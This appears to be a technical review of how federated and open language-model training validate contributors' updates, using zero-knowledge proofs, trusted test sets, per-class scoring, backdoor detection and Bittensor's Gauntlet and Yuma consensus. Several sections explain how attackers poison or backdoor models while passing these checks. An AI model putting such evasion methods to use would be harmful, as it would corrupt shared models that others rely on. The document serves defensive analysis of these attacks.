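A validator could instead run the test itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, list the three properties such a proof must have:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
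- **Soundness:** a cheating prover has a negligible chance of convincing anyone of a false one.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

To prove the result of a test, the validator first publishes a commitment to its data, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. It then proves a statement such as "I hold a dataset that matches this commitment, and this model's loss on it is 0.43." To do this, it must write the whole test as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Most of the systems below use a scheme called Groth16, whose proofs are about 128 bytes however long the computation is.

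The proof establishes that the validator did the arithmetic correctly on some dataset, but not that the examples are real, correctly labelled or typical. This gap is especially serious in *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), where each client tests its own model. After training, the client commits to its model and to a batch of its unused examples, and proves the model's loss on them. Other clients check the proofs and build on the updates with the lowest loss, and an update becomes final once clients with enough stake have built on it. The system learned faster and reached higher accuracy than two blockchain designs that test on public data.

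An attacker could defeat the basic version of this proof without breaking its cryptography. The attacker trains a harmful model and labels some images with the model's own answers. If the model is confident, its loss on these examples is close to zero, and the attacker can prove this truthfully. The other clients would then prefer the attacker's update to the honest ones. The proof covers the test but not the training, so it doesn't support Taherpour and Wang's claim that only correctly trained updates can influence the ledger. They do add defences against updates that barely change the model.

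Having someone other than the trainer test each update would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The group could also require every validator to commit to its data before any updates arrive, so that it has to test friends' and rivals' updates on the same examples. A dishonest validator could still commit to mislabelled data, or to examples that favour a kind of attack planned in advance.

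Proving the whole test also takes a lot of computation. If a network needs 10 million multiplications per example and the validator tests it on 1,000 examples, the proof must cover 10 billion multiplications. That is about 2,000 times as many as it takes to prove the cosine between two updates with 1.66 million parameters.

Commey and colleagues avoided most of this work. In their protocol, each client is meant to prove that the shared model's loss on its data is below a threshold, so the server learns only whether each client passed. But they acknowledge that the version they built checks only the final comparison, not whether the client ran the model. A client whose real loss was 2.3 could enter 0.3 and still produce a valid proof that its loss was below 0.5. Producing a proof took less than half a second for a digit classifier, but that doesn't include the time needed to prove that the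 client ran the model.

### Where a trusted party returns

Groth16 requires a setup that generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The setup uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs of false statements. If several parties run the setup together, it is safe as long as one of them deletes its part. In ZK-HybridFL, a committee of "oracles" runs it. The same committee proposes the ledger's first blocks, which everyone else accepts as correct. Taherpour and Wang note that another family of proofs, called STARKs, needs no secret setup but has larger proofs and takes more computation.

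Other designs prevent false test data by returning to a trusted dataset. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), a client proves its model's accuracy on a public dataset without revealing the model. An attacker can't invent the labels because everyone has them. But the group must agree on the dataset, and the task publisher supplies the key for making proofs. If the publisher also ran the setup alone, it could forge any client's accuracy.

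*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on a server with a root dataset of 400 examples. The server trains a benchmark model on them and sends it to the clients. Each client proves how close its model is to the benchmark, measured by cosine similarity, and only the best-scoring clients upload their models. This saves bandwidth, since a proof and a hash together take about 160 bytes. In a test with 20 clients whose data contained different amounts of noise, combining the four best-scoring models produced a better shared model than combining four chosen at random.

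The server must be honest, and a trusted third party generates the keys. A client could also get a perfect cosine score of 1 by skipping training and sending back the benchmark. Wang and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and leave enforcement to other proof systems. They measured proving times only for models of up to 4,096 parameters, and found that the keys grow in proportion to the model's size.

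*ByzSFL* proposes a way to use FLTrust when the updates are encrypted. Each client computes its own trust score, proves that it did so correctly and sends its encrypted, weighted update. Two servers split the central server's work. One checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. The other holds the reference dataset, generates the keys for both the encryption and the proofs, and decrypts only the total. This design makes ByzSFL about 100 times faster than earlier encrypted methods with comparable protection. If the two servers colluded, they could decrypt every client's update. The second server also sends the reference dataset to all the clients, including any attackers.

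A dishonest aggregator can also quietly leave out a client's update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without test data. Clients publish commitments to their updates on a board that nobody can edit. The aggregator drops the updates whose cosine similarity to the average is too low and averages the rest. It then proves that it correctly computed every similarity, applied the threshold and averaged the remaining updates. Anyone can check that the proof covers all the clients' commitments, without learning which updates the aggregator rejected.

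Across six attacks and three datasets, the model was on average 2.7 points less accurate than one trained with plain averaging and no attack. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider this acceptable for institutions such as hospitals, where collecting the scans takes far longer than a training round. The method still needs an honest majority of clients, because a dishonest majority could move the average that the aggregator compares each update with. The clients must also trust the aggregator with their updates, which it receives unencrypted.

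## What a small validation set misses

A validator can run a test honestly, and even prove that the arithmetic is correct, yet still reach the wrong verdict. Some of these errors come from sampling noise or a badly assembled test set, but others would remain even if every measurement were exact. An accuracy test can reject an honest client whose data are unusual, accept a model that contains a backdoor, or accept an update that an attacker designed to pass.

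### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model that sorts chest scans into healthy, pneumonia and a rare disease that only one of the ten treats. The shared model gets 90% of the healthy and pneumonia scans right but never recognises the rare disease. The specialist hospital trains on its own patients and sends an update that raises accuracy on the disease from 0 to 60% but lowers it on the other two classes to 88%. The other nine hospitals have no scans of the disease, so each measures only a two-point drop in accuracy. If the rule is to reject any update that lowers accuracy, all nine honestly vote against it.

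A shared test set might not help. If it has 1,000 scans and ten show the disease, the update gets six more of those ten right but about 20 more of the others wrong, so accuracy falls by 1.4 points. The update raises accuracy only if more than 3.2% of the scans show the disease. The hospital's update will probably fail again in the next round, so the model never learns to recognize the disease.

The test also measures the update alone, but the group would combine it with nine others, which might cancel much of the two-point drop. Validation loss can also mislead because, according to *FedVG* (2026), a network's last layer, which turns features into an answer, tends to absorb most of the bias in a client's data. The loss therefore depends heavily on that layer and can miss what the earlier layers learned from the client's data. *FedVG* instead scores clients by the gradient of the loss on a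 public validation set, which shows how the model's parameters would need to change to reduce that loss.

A simpler remedy is to compare each update with the others in its round. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, measure the change in validation accuracy $g_i$ that each update causes. They take the median $m$ of these changes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $m$. The score is

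$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the changes are normally distributed. The method rejects an update if $z_i$ is below −3.5.

Suppose ten updates change accuracy by 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5, −12 and −15 points, and the last two are malicious. A rule that rejects every update that lowers accuracy would keep only two of the eight honest ones. The median is −1.25 and the MAD is 1, so the relative rule rejects anything below −6.4 points. It keeps all eight honest updates, including the specialist hospital's −2, and rejects both malicious ones. A malicious update that lowers accuracy by 6 points would also pass.

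Shrestha and Joshi add a second check, which compares an update's direction and length with those of the round's median update. An update of ordinary length passes only if its cosine with the median update is at least 0.1. This check could remove the benefit for the specialist hospital, because an update that adds something no other update adds may be nearly at right angles to the median.

The experiment used handwritten digits and 50 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients training in each round. The attackers labelled every digit as the next one up. A coordinator held 1,000 validation images. The table gives percentages, averaged over five runs.

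| | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8 | 88.6 |
| Honest updates kept | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Final accuracy | 98.4 | 95.3 |
| Final accuracy with trust weights but no rejection | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Final accuracy with plain averaging | 72.8 | 79.6 |

The method lost about a tenth of honest updates on moderately uneven data, with or without attackers, and nearly a quarter on very uneven data. Shrestha and Joshi acknowledge that their figures do not show which clients these updates came from. If the same few clients with unusual data lost most of their updates, the method would still fail to protect the clients it was meant to protect.

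In the fourth row, the coordinator accepted every update and weighted each client by its scores in the current and earlier rounds. This was at least as accurate as rejecting updates, so the group didn't need to reject anyone to get a good model against flipped labels. Rejection matters more when an accepted update earns a reward or a better reputation.

The relative score also needs a representative median. With ten attackers among 50 clients, a random draw of ten clients includes at least five attackers in 1.8% of rounds. Shrestha and Joshi tested no other attack and did not vary the thresholds.

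### Scoring each class separately

The specialist hospital's update looks bad mainly because the test adds up all the scans. If the validators averaged the three classes' accuracies instead, the update would score (−2 − 2 + 60) / 3, a gain of about 19 points. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, score clients class by class and give more weight to the classes that the models find hardest. For client $d$,

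$$S_d = \sum_k \left[\max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right]$$

Here $L_{k,d}$ is the loss of the client's model on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average of that loss over all clients, and $\bar L$ is the average over all classes. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the mean absolute deviation, so when the fraction equals 1, the client beats the average by a typical margin. Valadi and colleagues set $s_1$ and $C$ to 3. They start $s_2$ at 3 and adjust it each round to the value that gives the lowest validation loss. The server then averages the updates in proportion to the scores.

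If the average losses are 0.4 for healthy scans, 0.5 for pneumonia and 2.1 for the rare disease, $\bar L$ is 1. The disease then gets a multiplier of $2.1^3$, or 9.3, and the other classes get 1. A client that is average on every class scores 27. If the specialist hospital is one typical margin worse than average on each common class and one typical margin better on the disease, it scores 27 − 3 − 3 + 27.8, or about 49. The server gives the hospital almost twice the weight of an average client, but a vote on overall accuracy would have excluded it.

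Valadi and colleagues tested a similar case on CIFAR-10 by removing two of the ten classes from 70% of the clients. Most methods, including plain averaging, ended with accuracy near zero on those two classes, but FedVal learned them. An older method that drops the clients with the highest loss on the server's data also learned them to some extent, probably because clients with all ten classes did better on a balanced test set. On FEMNIST, where lowercase letters are scarce, FedVal raised accuracy on them from 32% under plain averaging to 53%, while accuracy on the more common characters was similar.

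In FedVal, a trusted server holds the validation set. One image per class was enough to stop an attack on overall accuracy, and about 7.5 per class stopped attackers who labelled horses as deer. Valadi and colleagues recommend ten per class. But the only hospital that has ten labelled scans of the rare disease is the one under test. Without a trusted server, the other hospitals would have to accept scans that they cannot compare with their own.

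Average accuracy can also hide harm to groups other than classes. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who swap a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, in their training data. It measures the harm on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, as the gap in true positive rate between racial groups. With 20% of clients malicious and non-IID data, accuracy under plain averaging fell only from 65.5% to 64.9%, while the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.41. FLTrust did not prevent this harm either. On IID data, its accuracy fell by less than a point, but its gap rose from 0.10 to 0.20.

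GuardFed multiplies an FLTrust-style direction score by a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, and drops clients whose score falls below a threshold. The server holds 1% of the training data and generates four times as many artificial records from it. In the COMPAS tests, the gap stayed at or below 0.055 and accuracy stayed above 65% under every attack. As with FedVal, the validators must know in advance which groups to check. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) found that three robust training methods used as defences can themselves introduce unfairness.

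### Backdoors

The validation set probably contains none of the inputs that trigger a backdoor. In the earlier example, the classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. If one of 1,000 validation images shows a striped car, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and if none does, accuracy may not change.

Planting a backdoor can have side effects, though. Training the model to call some cars birds may also make it misjudge a few ordinary cars. If the error rate on cars rises from 8% to 14%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation, but the error rate on cars has nearly doubled. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, look for jumps of this kind. Their method works as follows:

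1. Clients train and a central server combines their updates, using secure aggregation if the group wants it.
2. The server picks ten clients at random as validators. It sends them the combined model and the 21 most recently accepted models.
3. Each validator runs all the models on its own data. For every class it records the share of examples that the model misses and the share that the model wrongly assigns to that class, then calculates how these rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each step gives 20 numbers.
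4. The validator measures how isolated the newest set of 20 numbers is from the earlier ones, using a standard outlier test. It votes to reject the model if the result is higher than the recent average.
5. If enough validators vote to reject, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model.

The number of votes needed to reject an update is a compromise, since some honest validators have too few examples to notice a problem. Andreina and colleagues recommend requiring five to seven votes out of ten. Up to half of the validators misjudged the model in the attacks that were hardest to detect, and on that basis the researchers estimate that the method can tolerate at most three malicious validators in ten.

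BaFFLe tests its defense on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550. One attacker replaced the shared model with a backdoored one, and no validator had any examples of the backdoor. The defense detected every attack and rejected fewer than 5% of honest models. When the server checked models alone on CIFAR-10, it rejected between 11% and 19% of honest models, so the variety in the clients' data helped. However, the defense depends on its settings. With a history of 10 changes instead of 20, it missed every attack on FEMNIST. Each setting also involved few attacks, so the 100% detection rate is less precise than it sounds.

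BaFFLe takes over only the server's job of judging the model. The server still chooses the clients, combines their updates, stores the old models and counts the votes. Validators see only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation but can't identify which client sent a backdoor. Sending the old models also takes about 200 MB of bandwidth per validator when each model is 10 MB, which Andreina and colleagues think compression could cut to 20 MB.

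*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) later tested BaFFLe against an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to an ordinary one. BaFFLe had 30 clean rounds to build up a history, but the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. Rieger and colleagues blame BaFFLe's reliance on the model's final answers, which any careful attacker will try to keep normal. The test may also have been harsher than BaFFLe's designers intended, because in CrowdGuard's default setting nine of 20 clients were malicious, well above three in ten, and the model was less fully trained.

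Their own method, CrowdGuard, has clients examine each submitted model separately, including the outputs of its hidden layers as well as its predictions. Using its own data, each client measures how far the outputs of each model's layers have moved from the shared model's, and repeatedly removes outliers until the remaining models look alike. The server groups the voting clients into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common verdict in the other. In almost every experiment, CrowdGuard identified all the poisoned and all the honest models, even with 49% of clients malicious. The exception was the first round of training from a randomly initialized model, when it accepted every poisoned model but the backdoor did not survive.

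Showing clients one another's models would leak private data, so CrowdGuard runs the checks inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that keep their contents secret even from the machine's owner. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds. The hospitals have to trust the processor's maker, and phones may lack suitable hardware. CrowdGuard's designers reported the near-perfect scores and also designed the adaptive attacks against it.

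Backdoors are harder to stop when there is no server. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences in peer-to-peer networks of 20 clients, 15% of them malicious. One defence was UBAR, in which each node tests its neighbours' models on its own data and discards those that do worse than its own model. The attacks included Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, and IBA, which optimises the trigger itself. The table gives UBAR's results in per cent. Backdoor success is measured at the worst-affected honest node.

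| | Backdoor success, IID | Backdoor success, non-IID | Lowest accuracy of an honest node, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 12.8 | 22.6 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 72.3 | 80.7 | 71.0 |
| Traffic signs, Neurotoxin | 5.3 | 7.3 | 79.5 |
| Traffic signs, IBA | 4.6 | 40.2 | 83.0 |

UBAR did well against the weaker attack and on IID traffic signs. But in all six non-IID tests, its worst node was less accurate than the worst node under any other defence. Bouchiha and colleagues attributed a similar loss on motion-sensor data to UBAR's high rate of false rejections. On CIFAR-10, the loss test therefore rejected honest neighbours while failing to stop IBA. None of the other 12 defences stopped IBA on CIFAR-10 either, and its success rate was at least 67% under all of them. The benchmark left out defences that need a root dataset, because a network without a server has nobody to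 hold one.

### Attackers who design around the test

An attacker who knows how the group scores updates can search for the update that does the most harm while still scoring above the threshold. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) does this by adding the defence's scoring function to the malicious clients' training loss, or a smooth approximation of it if the real function has no usable gradient. Such attacks easily broke every existing backdoor defence the paper evaluated.

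An attacker can also spread the harm over many rounds. Suppose the validators tolerate a loss of up to 0.5 points per round because honest updates often cause one. If honest clients gain 0.1 points per round and the attacker takes away 0.5, the model loses 20 points in 50 rounds without failing the test. Comparing each new model with the one from 20 rounds earlier would reveal a loss of eight points. BaFFLe instead compares the size of each step with the size of earlier steps, and every harmful model that passes becomes part of its history. Bouchiha and colleagues describe the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, where poisoned updates spread and contaminate the model that each node uses for comparison, so later poisoned updates look normal.

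When scores compare clients with one another, one attacker can distort the comparison to help another. Valadi and colleagues mention this risk for FedVal, which uses averages. Suppose eight honest clients have a loss of 0.5 on some class and an attacker has 1.5. The attacker is 4.5 mean absolute deviations worse than average and gets no credit for that class. If a second attacker then sends a model with a loss of 100, the average jumps to 10.6, and the first attacker looks better than average and scores almost the same as the honest clients. This can happen in classification because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, although Valadi and colleagues consider the problem mostly irrelevant there because they treat the loss as limited. Capping the loss, which they suggest for other tasks, would help, and so would using medians, as Shrestha and Joshi do.

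All of these attacks are easier when the attacker has the validation examples and can work out which changes to the model won't affect its score. If the examples are private, the attacker has to estimate this from its own data. Andreina and colleagues argue that the estimate will be poor when clients' data differ, and their experiments give this some support. They had the attacker adjust its model until it misclassified only the backdoor examples in the attacker's own data. A server checking alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings, while a server checking with ten clients missed none.

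Using several validators with different data also makes a bad model less likely to pass by chance, but how much less depends on the voting rule. Suppose an attacker's model has a 60% chance of failing each validator's test, independently of the others. If five of ten votes are enough to reject a model, the group rejects this one 83% of the time. If the attacker hides the attack better, so that each test catches it only 30% of the time, the group rejects it only 15% of the time. Letting a single vote reject the model would raise that rate to 97%, but if honest models fail each test 10% of the time, the group would also reject 65% of honest models.

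Keeping validation data private does not stop every attack. An attacker whose data resemble everyone else's can estimate the safe directions quite well, and secrecy doesn't help if nobody's examples contain the trigger. The attacker also learns in each round whether its update was accepted and can adjust the next one.

How well a defence works depends heavily on how much the attackers know about it. Testing updates on trusted data works very well against crude attacks. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, five of ten clients sent random noise, reversed their updates or flipped their labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 64.9% and 65.5%, compared with 67.0% without an attack, while plain averaging fell to between 2% and 32%. FedVal converged with 80% of clients malicious, but those attackers designed their updates to get past Krum-style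 rules, not FedVal.

Mouri and colleagues found similar results with an attack that uses no knowledge of the defence. Across eight experiments on six datasets, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 8.8 points under FLTrust and by 44 to 79 points under FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. FLTrust was the only defence that held in every experiment. But it failed in Molodtsov and colleagues' tests, where clients trained for longer between rounds, so a root dataset does not guarantee protection. SLVR, which tests updates on clients' hidden data, did well against attackers who knew the method, but those attackers were cautious.

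### Choosing a threshold

Most of these methods have a cut-off, and making it stricter rejects more malicious updates but also more honest ones. In an invented example, a group receives 100 updates per round and rejects any whose change in validation accuracy falls below a threshold. Eighty updates come from ordinary honest clients and raise accuracy by 0.5 points on average. Ten come from honest clients with unusual data and lower it by 2 points on average, and ten come from careful attackers and lower it by 3. For each type of client, the measured changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

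| Threshold | Ordinary honest updates rejected, of 80 | Unusual honest updates rejected, of 10 | Malicious updates accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 5.3 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| −2.5 points | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| −4 points | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

No threshold does well on both of the last two columns, because the unusual clients and the attackers score almost the same on this test. More validation examples would help only if sampling noise caused most of the spread, and even then the two groups' averages would be only a point apart. A score that separates the groups would help more. For example, if the unusual clients are specialist hospitals and the test set includes their disease, per-class scoring would raise their average well above zero without changing the attackers' average.

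The results in the table also hold only if the attackers don't react. If the group moves the threshold from −4 to −1, attackers can still get 84% of their updates accepted by making them three points less harmful. The stricter threshold therefore limits the damage they do to accuracy, but it also rejects most of the unusual clients' updates. A backdoor that leaves validation accuracy unchanged would pass at any of the three thresholds about as often as an honest update.

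## Loss-based validation in open language-model training

In the largest experiments with loss-based validation, strangers train a language model together over the internet and earn tokens for updates that lower its loss. The clients contribute computing power instead of private data, and the system assigns each of them a part of the public training text.

Training a language model on public text removes several difficulties of ordinary federated learning. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the text needs no separate labels. Any validator can draw test passages from the same public text, so the group needs neither a root dataset nor anyone's private records. Clients train on random parts of one collection, so their data is close to IID and honest updates seldom look abnormal. An attacker can read the whole collection but can't tailor an update to passages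 that a validator picks later. Another client may have trained on some of the test passages, so they aren't strictly held out, but this matters little in a collection of a trillion tokens.

### How Gauntlet scores clients

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on the Bittensor blockchain. Clients send their updates in the form of a gradient, which points towards higher loss, so the validator subtracts them. If $\Delta_p$ is client $p$'s update and $D$ a random sample of the training text, then

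$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p = L(w, D) - L(w - \beta\,\Delta_p,\ D)$$

This is Zeno's score without the penalty on update size. The step $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate $\alpha$ that the group uses for the combined update, because one client's update is much noisier than an average of many. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, each client adds independent noise of length 3, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. A step of 0.3 along the average of 15 updates lowers the loss by about 0.23. The same step along a single honest update raises the loss by 0.15, while a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Too large a step would therefore cause the validator to penalise honest clients, and Lidin and colleagues found that it also made the ranking of clients inconsistent.

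Even with the smaller step, a client following the same strategy could get very different scores in neighbouring rounds. A validator has time to test only a few clients per round, so it can't fairly compare raw scores from different rounds. A good client might score 0.006 when the model is improving slowly, and a worse one 0.020 when it is improving fast. Within a single round, however, the order of the scores was reliable, and clients that processed more text ranked higher. Each validator therefore ranks a few randomly chosen clients by LossScore and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The resulting LossRating builds up over many rounds.

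Ranking discards the size of the differences between updates. An update that would wreck the model and one that is slightly worse than its competitors can each finish last in separate comparisons, and both senders lose rating as if they had done equally badly.

### Catching copied work

All updates are public, so a client could copy someone else's and submit it as its own, or register under several names and send the same update from each. Gauntlet counters this by giving every client different text in each round. The validator computes the LossScore on the client's assigned text and on random text, and keeps a running average of which is higher:

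$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{LossScore}_p^{\text{assigned}} - \mathrm{LossScore}_p^{\text{random}}\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how slowly the average changes. An update usually helps most on the text that produced it. If an honest client's update does better on its assigned text than on other text in 80% of tests, $\mu_p$ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update does better on the assigned text only about half the time, so the copier's $\mu_p$ stays near zero. A client's overall score is $\mu_p$ times its LossRating, so a copier scores low even with a high rating.

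The formula uses only the sign of the difference, so a client might pass by copying an update and adding a little training on its own text before the short submission window closes. The test makes Sybil attacks require more computation, because the attacker has to train separately for every false identity in the same round, though Douceur's objection about attackers with more hardware still applies.

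Validators can also run checks that need little compute on many more clients than they can test. A client fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format. Clients also send two parameter values from each tensor (block of parameters) of their current model, and the validator divides the average difference from its own copy by $\alpha$. Gauntlet moves every parameter up or down by exactly $\alpha$ each round, so the result estimates how many steps apart the two models are. A client fails if they are more than three steps apart. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its value.

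Finally, the validator subtracts the lowest client's score from everyone's, squares the results and shares out rewards in proportion. Squaring is meant to encourage someone with ten GPUs to run one strong client instead of ten weak ones, but the strong client earns more only if its score after the subtraction is more than $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times that of each weak one.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

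Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and the network paid clients in tokens with real value. Each validator tested five clients per round, and the 15 clients with the best overall scores had their updates combined with equal weight.

| | Gauntlet run | Central training with the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 120 billion |
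| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

The loss fell faster than in central training during the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues think the rewards led clients to process more text than the standard script required, or to tune their settings.

Each round, a validator tested five updates and accepted 15, so at least ten were accepted untested. Gauntlet mostly evaluates clients by their record, whereas Zeno evaluates each update before using it. In Gauntlet, a client can earn a place among the 15 with good updates and then send a harmful one. That update goes into the model unless the validator tests the client that round and the client's overall score falls far enough for it to lose its place.

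Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do damage before its sender loses rating. An attacker might, for example, send an update 1,000 times longer than everyone else's. Keeping only the sign of each combined value limits how far the model moves, but the attacker would still choose almost the entire direction. LossScore wouldn't catch the scaling, because the test also applies the sign step, and multiplying an update by 1,000 doesn't change its signs. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless write that badly scaled updates often score poorly.

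Their remedy is to rescale every update to the same length before combining them, so an attacker supplies only one of 15 equally sized updates. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine clients, but give no figures. An attacker could still concentrate its update on the parameters where it has the most effect. If the other 14 updates nearly cancel on some parameter, summing to 0.01, an attacker that sends −0.02 reverses the step, and the sign rule moves that parameter as far as any other. Such parameters matter little to ordinary performance, which makes them well suited to a backdoor, much as in the Neurotoxin attack.

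### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the team behind Gauntlet, now called Covenant AI, reported a much larger run in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Clients trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They could join without approval, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Clients trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, between exchanges. An uncompressed update would be 288 GB at four bytes per parameter, so clients sent only the largest changes, at low precision, which cut the size to about 2 GB.

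Gauntlet accepted up to 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 clients submitted an update each round and 16.9 were accepted, and at least 70 different clients contributed over the run. The system scaled updates relative to the median length in the round rather than to a fixed length. If 19 updates have a length near 1 and one has a length of 1,000, the median stays near 1 and the long update is scaled down to about 1. This limits an attacker's influence but doesn't correct the direction of the attacker's update. If 19 honest updates agreed exactly and one client reversed its own, the model would move 90% as far as it would with 20 honest updates. Five reversed updates out of 20 would halve the step.

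Lidin and colleagues compared the model with K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which other organisations trained in data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet whose organisers approved every participant. Scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
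| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven benchmarks and beat K2 on three. The models used different data and training recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of open participation. They do show that a training run with open participation can produce a model at the level of a good 2023 model. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, considers the result meaningful but a long way from the frontier. The run used roughly 160 chips at a time, while leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands.

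### Training success and resistance to attack

Both runs show that loss-based validation can keep a large group of paid strangers productive. They also provide some evidence against free-riding, because the models trained well even though clients could have earned tokens by copying.

The two training runs are much weaker evidence that loss-based validation withstands sabotage. Nobody knows how many clients, if any, were trying to damage either model, and a backdoor would leave the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Lidin and colleagues simulated only two kinds of unusual client for Gauntlet, neither of them malicious. One processed twice as much text as the default, and the other had a model that was three rounds behind. LossRating separated both from a normal client. The main text on Covenant-72B describes no attack experiment. The attacks that broke other defences, such as the small shifts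 of *A Little Is Enough*, remain untested against Gauntlet.

*SENTINEL* (2026) shows what such testing could look like, although in a different arrangement, where each participant holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The method tracks running averages of the values passed between participants and flags unusual values. *SENTINEL* covers more than 75 attack set-ups and reports F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged participants that are malicious with the share of malicious participants that get flagged.

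### Who decides what goes into the model

Bittensor divides its work among subnets, separate contests in which validators score the participants and the network pays both in newly issued tokens. Subnet 3 hosted the two training runs. Each validator gives every client a weight, and Yuma consensus, the network's rule for reconciling those weights, uses a median that counts validators by stake. If validator $i$ holds a fraction $S_i$ of the stake and gives client $j$ the weight $W_{ij}$, the consensus weight is

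$$\bar W_j = \max\Big\{\, w \,:\, \sum_{i:\ W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa \Big\}$$

This is the highest weight supported by validators with at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the stake, where $\kappa$ is normally 0.5. The network lowers any weight above this level to match it. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a client weights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60. Only 25% of the stake supports 0.60, but 60% supports 0.12, so the network lowers the third weight to 0.12. This reduces the client's stake-weighted total from 0.232 to 0.112.

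The rule limits favouritism better than it limits bad-mouthing. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* correctly states that a minority cannot lower an honest client's consensus weight, but the client's pay also depends on the individual weights, and the network never raises a low one. Suppose two clients deserve equal pay, and validators with 60% of the stake give each a weight of 0.5. Validators with the other 40% give the first client 0 and the second 1, which the network cuts to 0.5. The stake-weighted totals are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first client gets 37.5% of the pay instead of half. The minority validators lose some of their own rewards for the excessive weight on the second client, but the formulas never deduct anything from their stake.

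The scheme assumes that validators with most of the stake are honest, and it works less well when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, a group with 60% of the stake kept its share against a colluding minority if its clients did 60% of the useful work and all its validators agreed. When its validators' weights varied by 40% of their average, its clients had to do 73% of the work.

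Some validators don't run the tests. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that a validator can read the others' published weights and submit their stake-weighted median. Because the network rewards agreement with the median, copiers have earned more per token of stake than any single honest validator. Subnets can now temporarily hide new weights so that copies are out of date, but this helps only if the clients' ranking changes in the meantime. In the worst case, a few validators do all the testing and the rest copy their results.

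Yuma consensus decides only who gets paid. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake published the list of 15 accepted clients and the location of the saved model that newcomers started from. That validator doesn't need a majority. If four validators hold 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the stake, the one with 30% chooses every update that enters the model. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise it.

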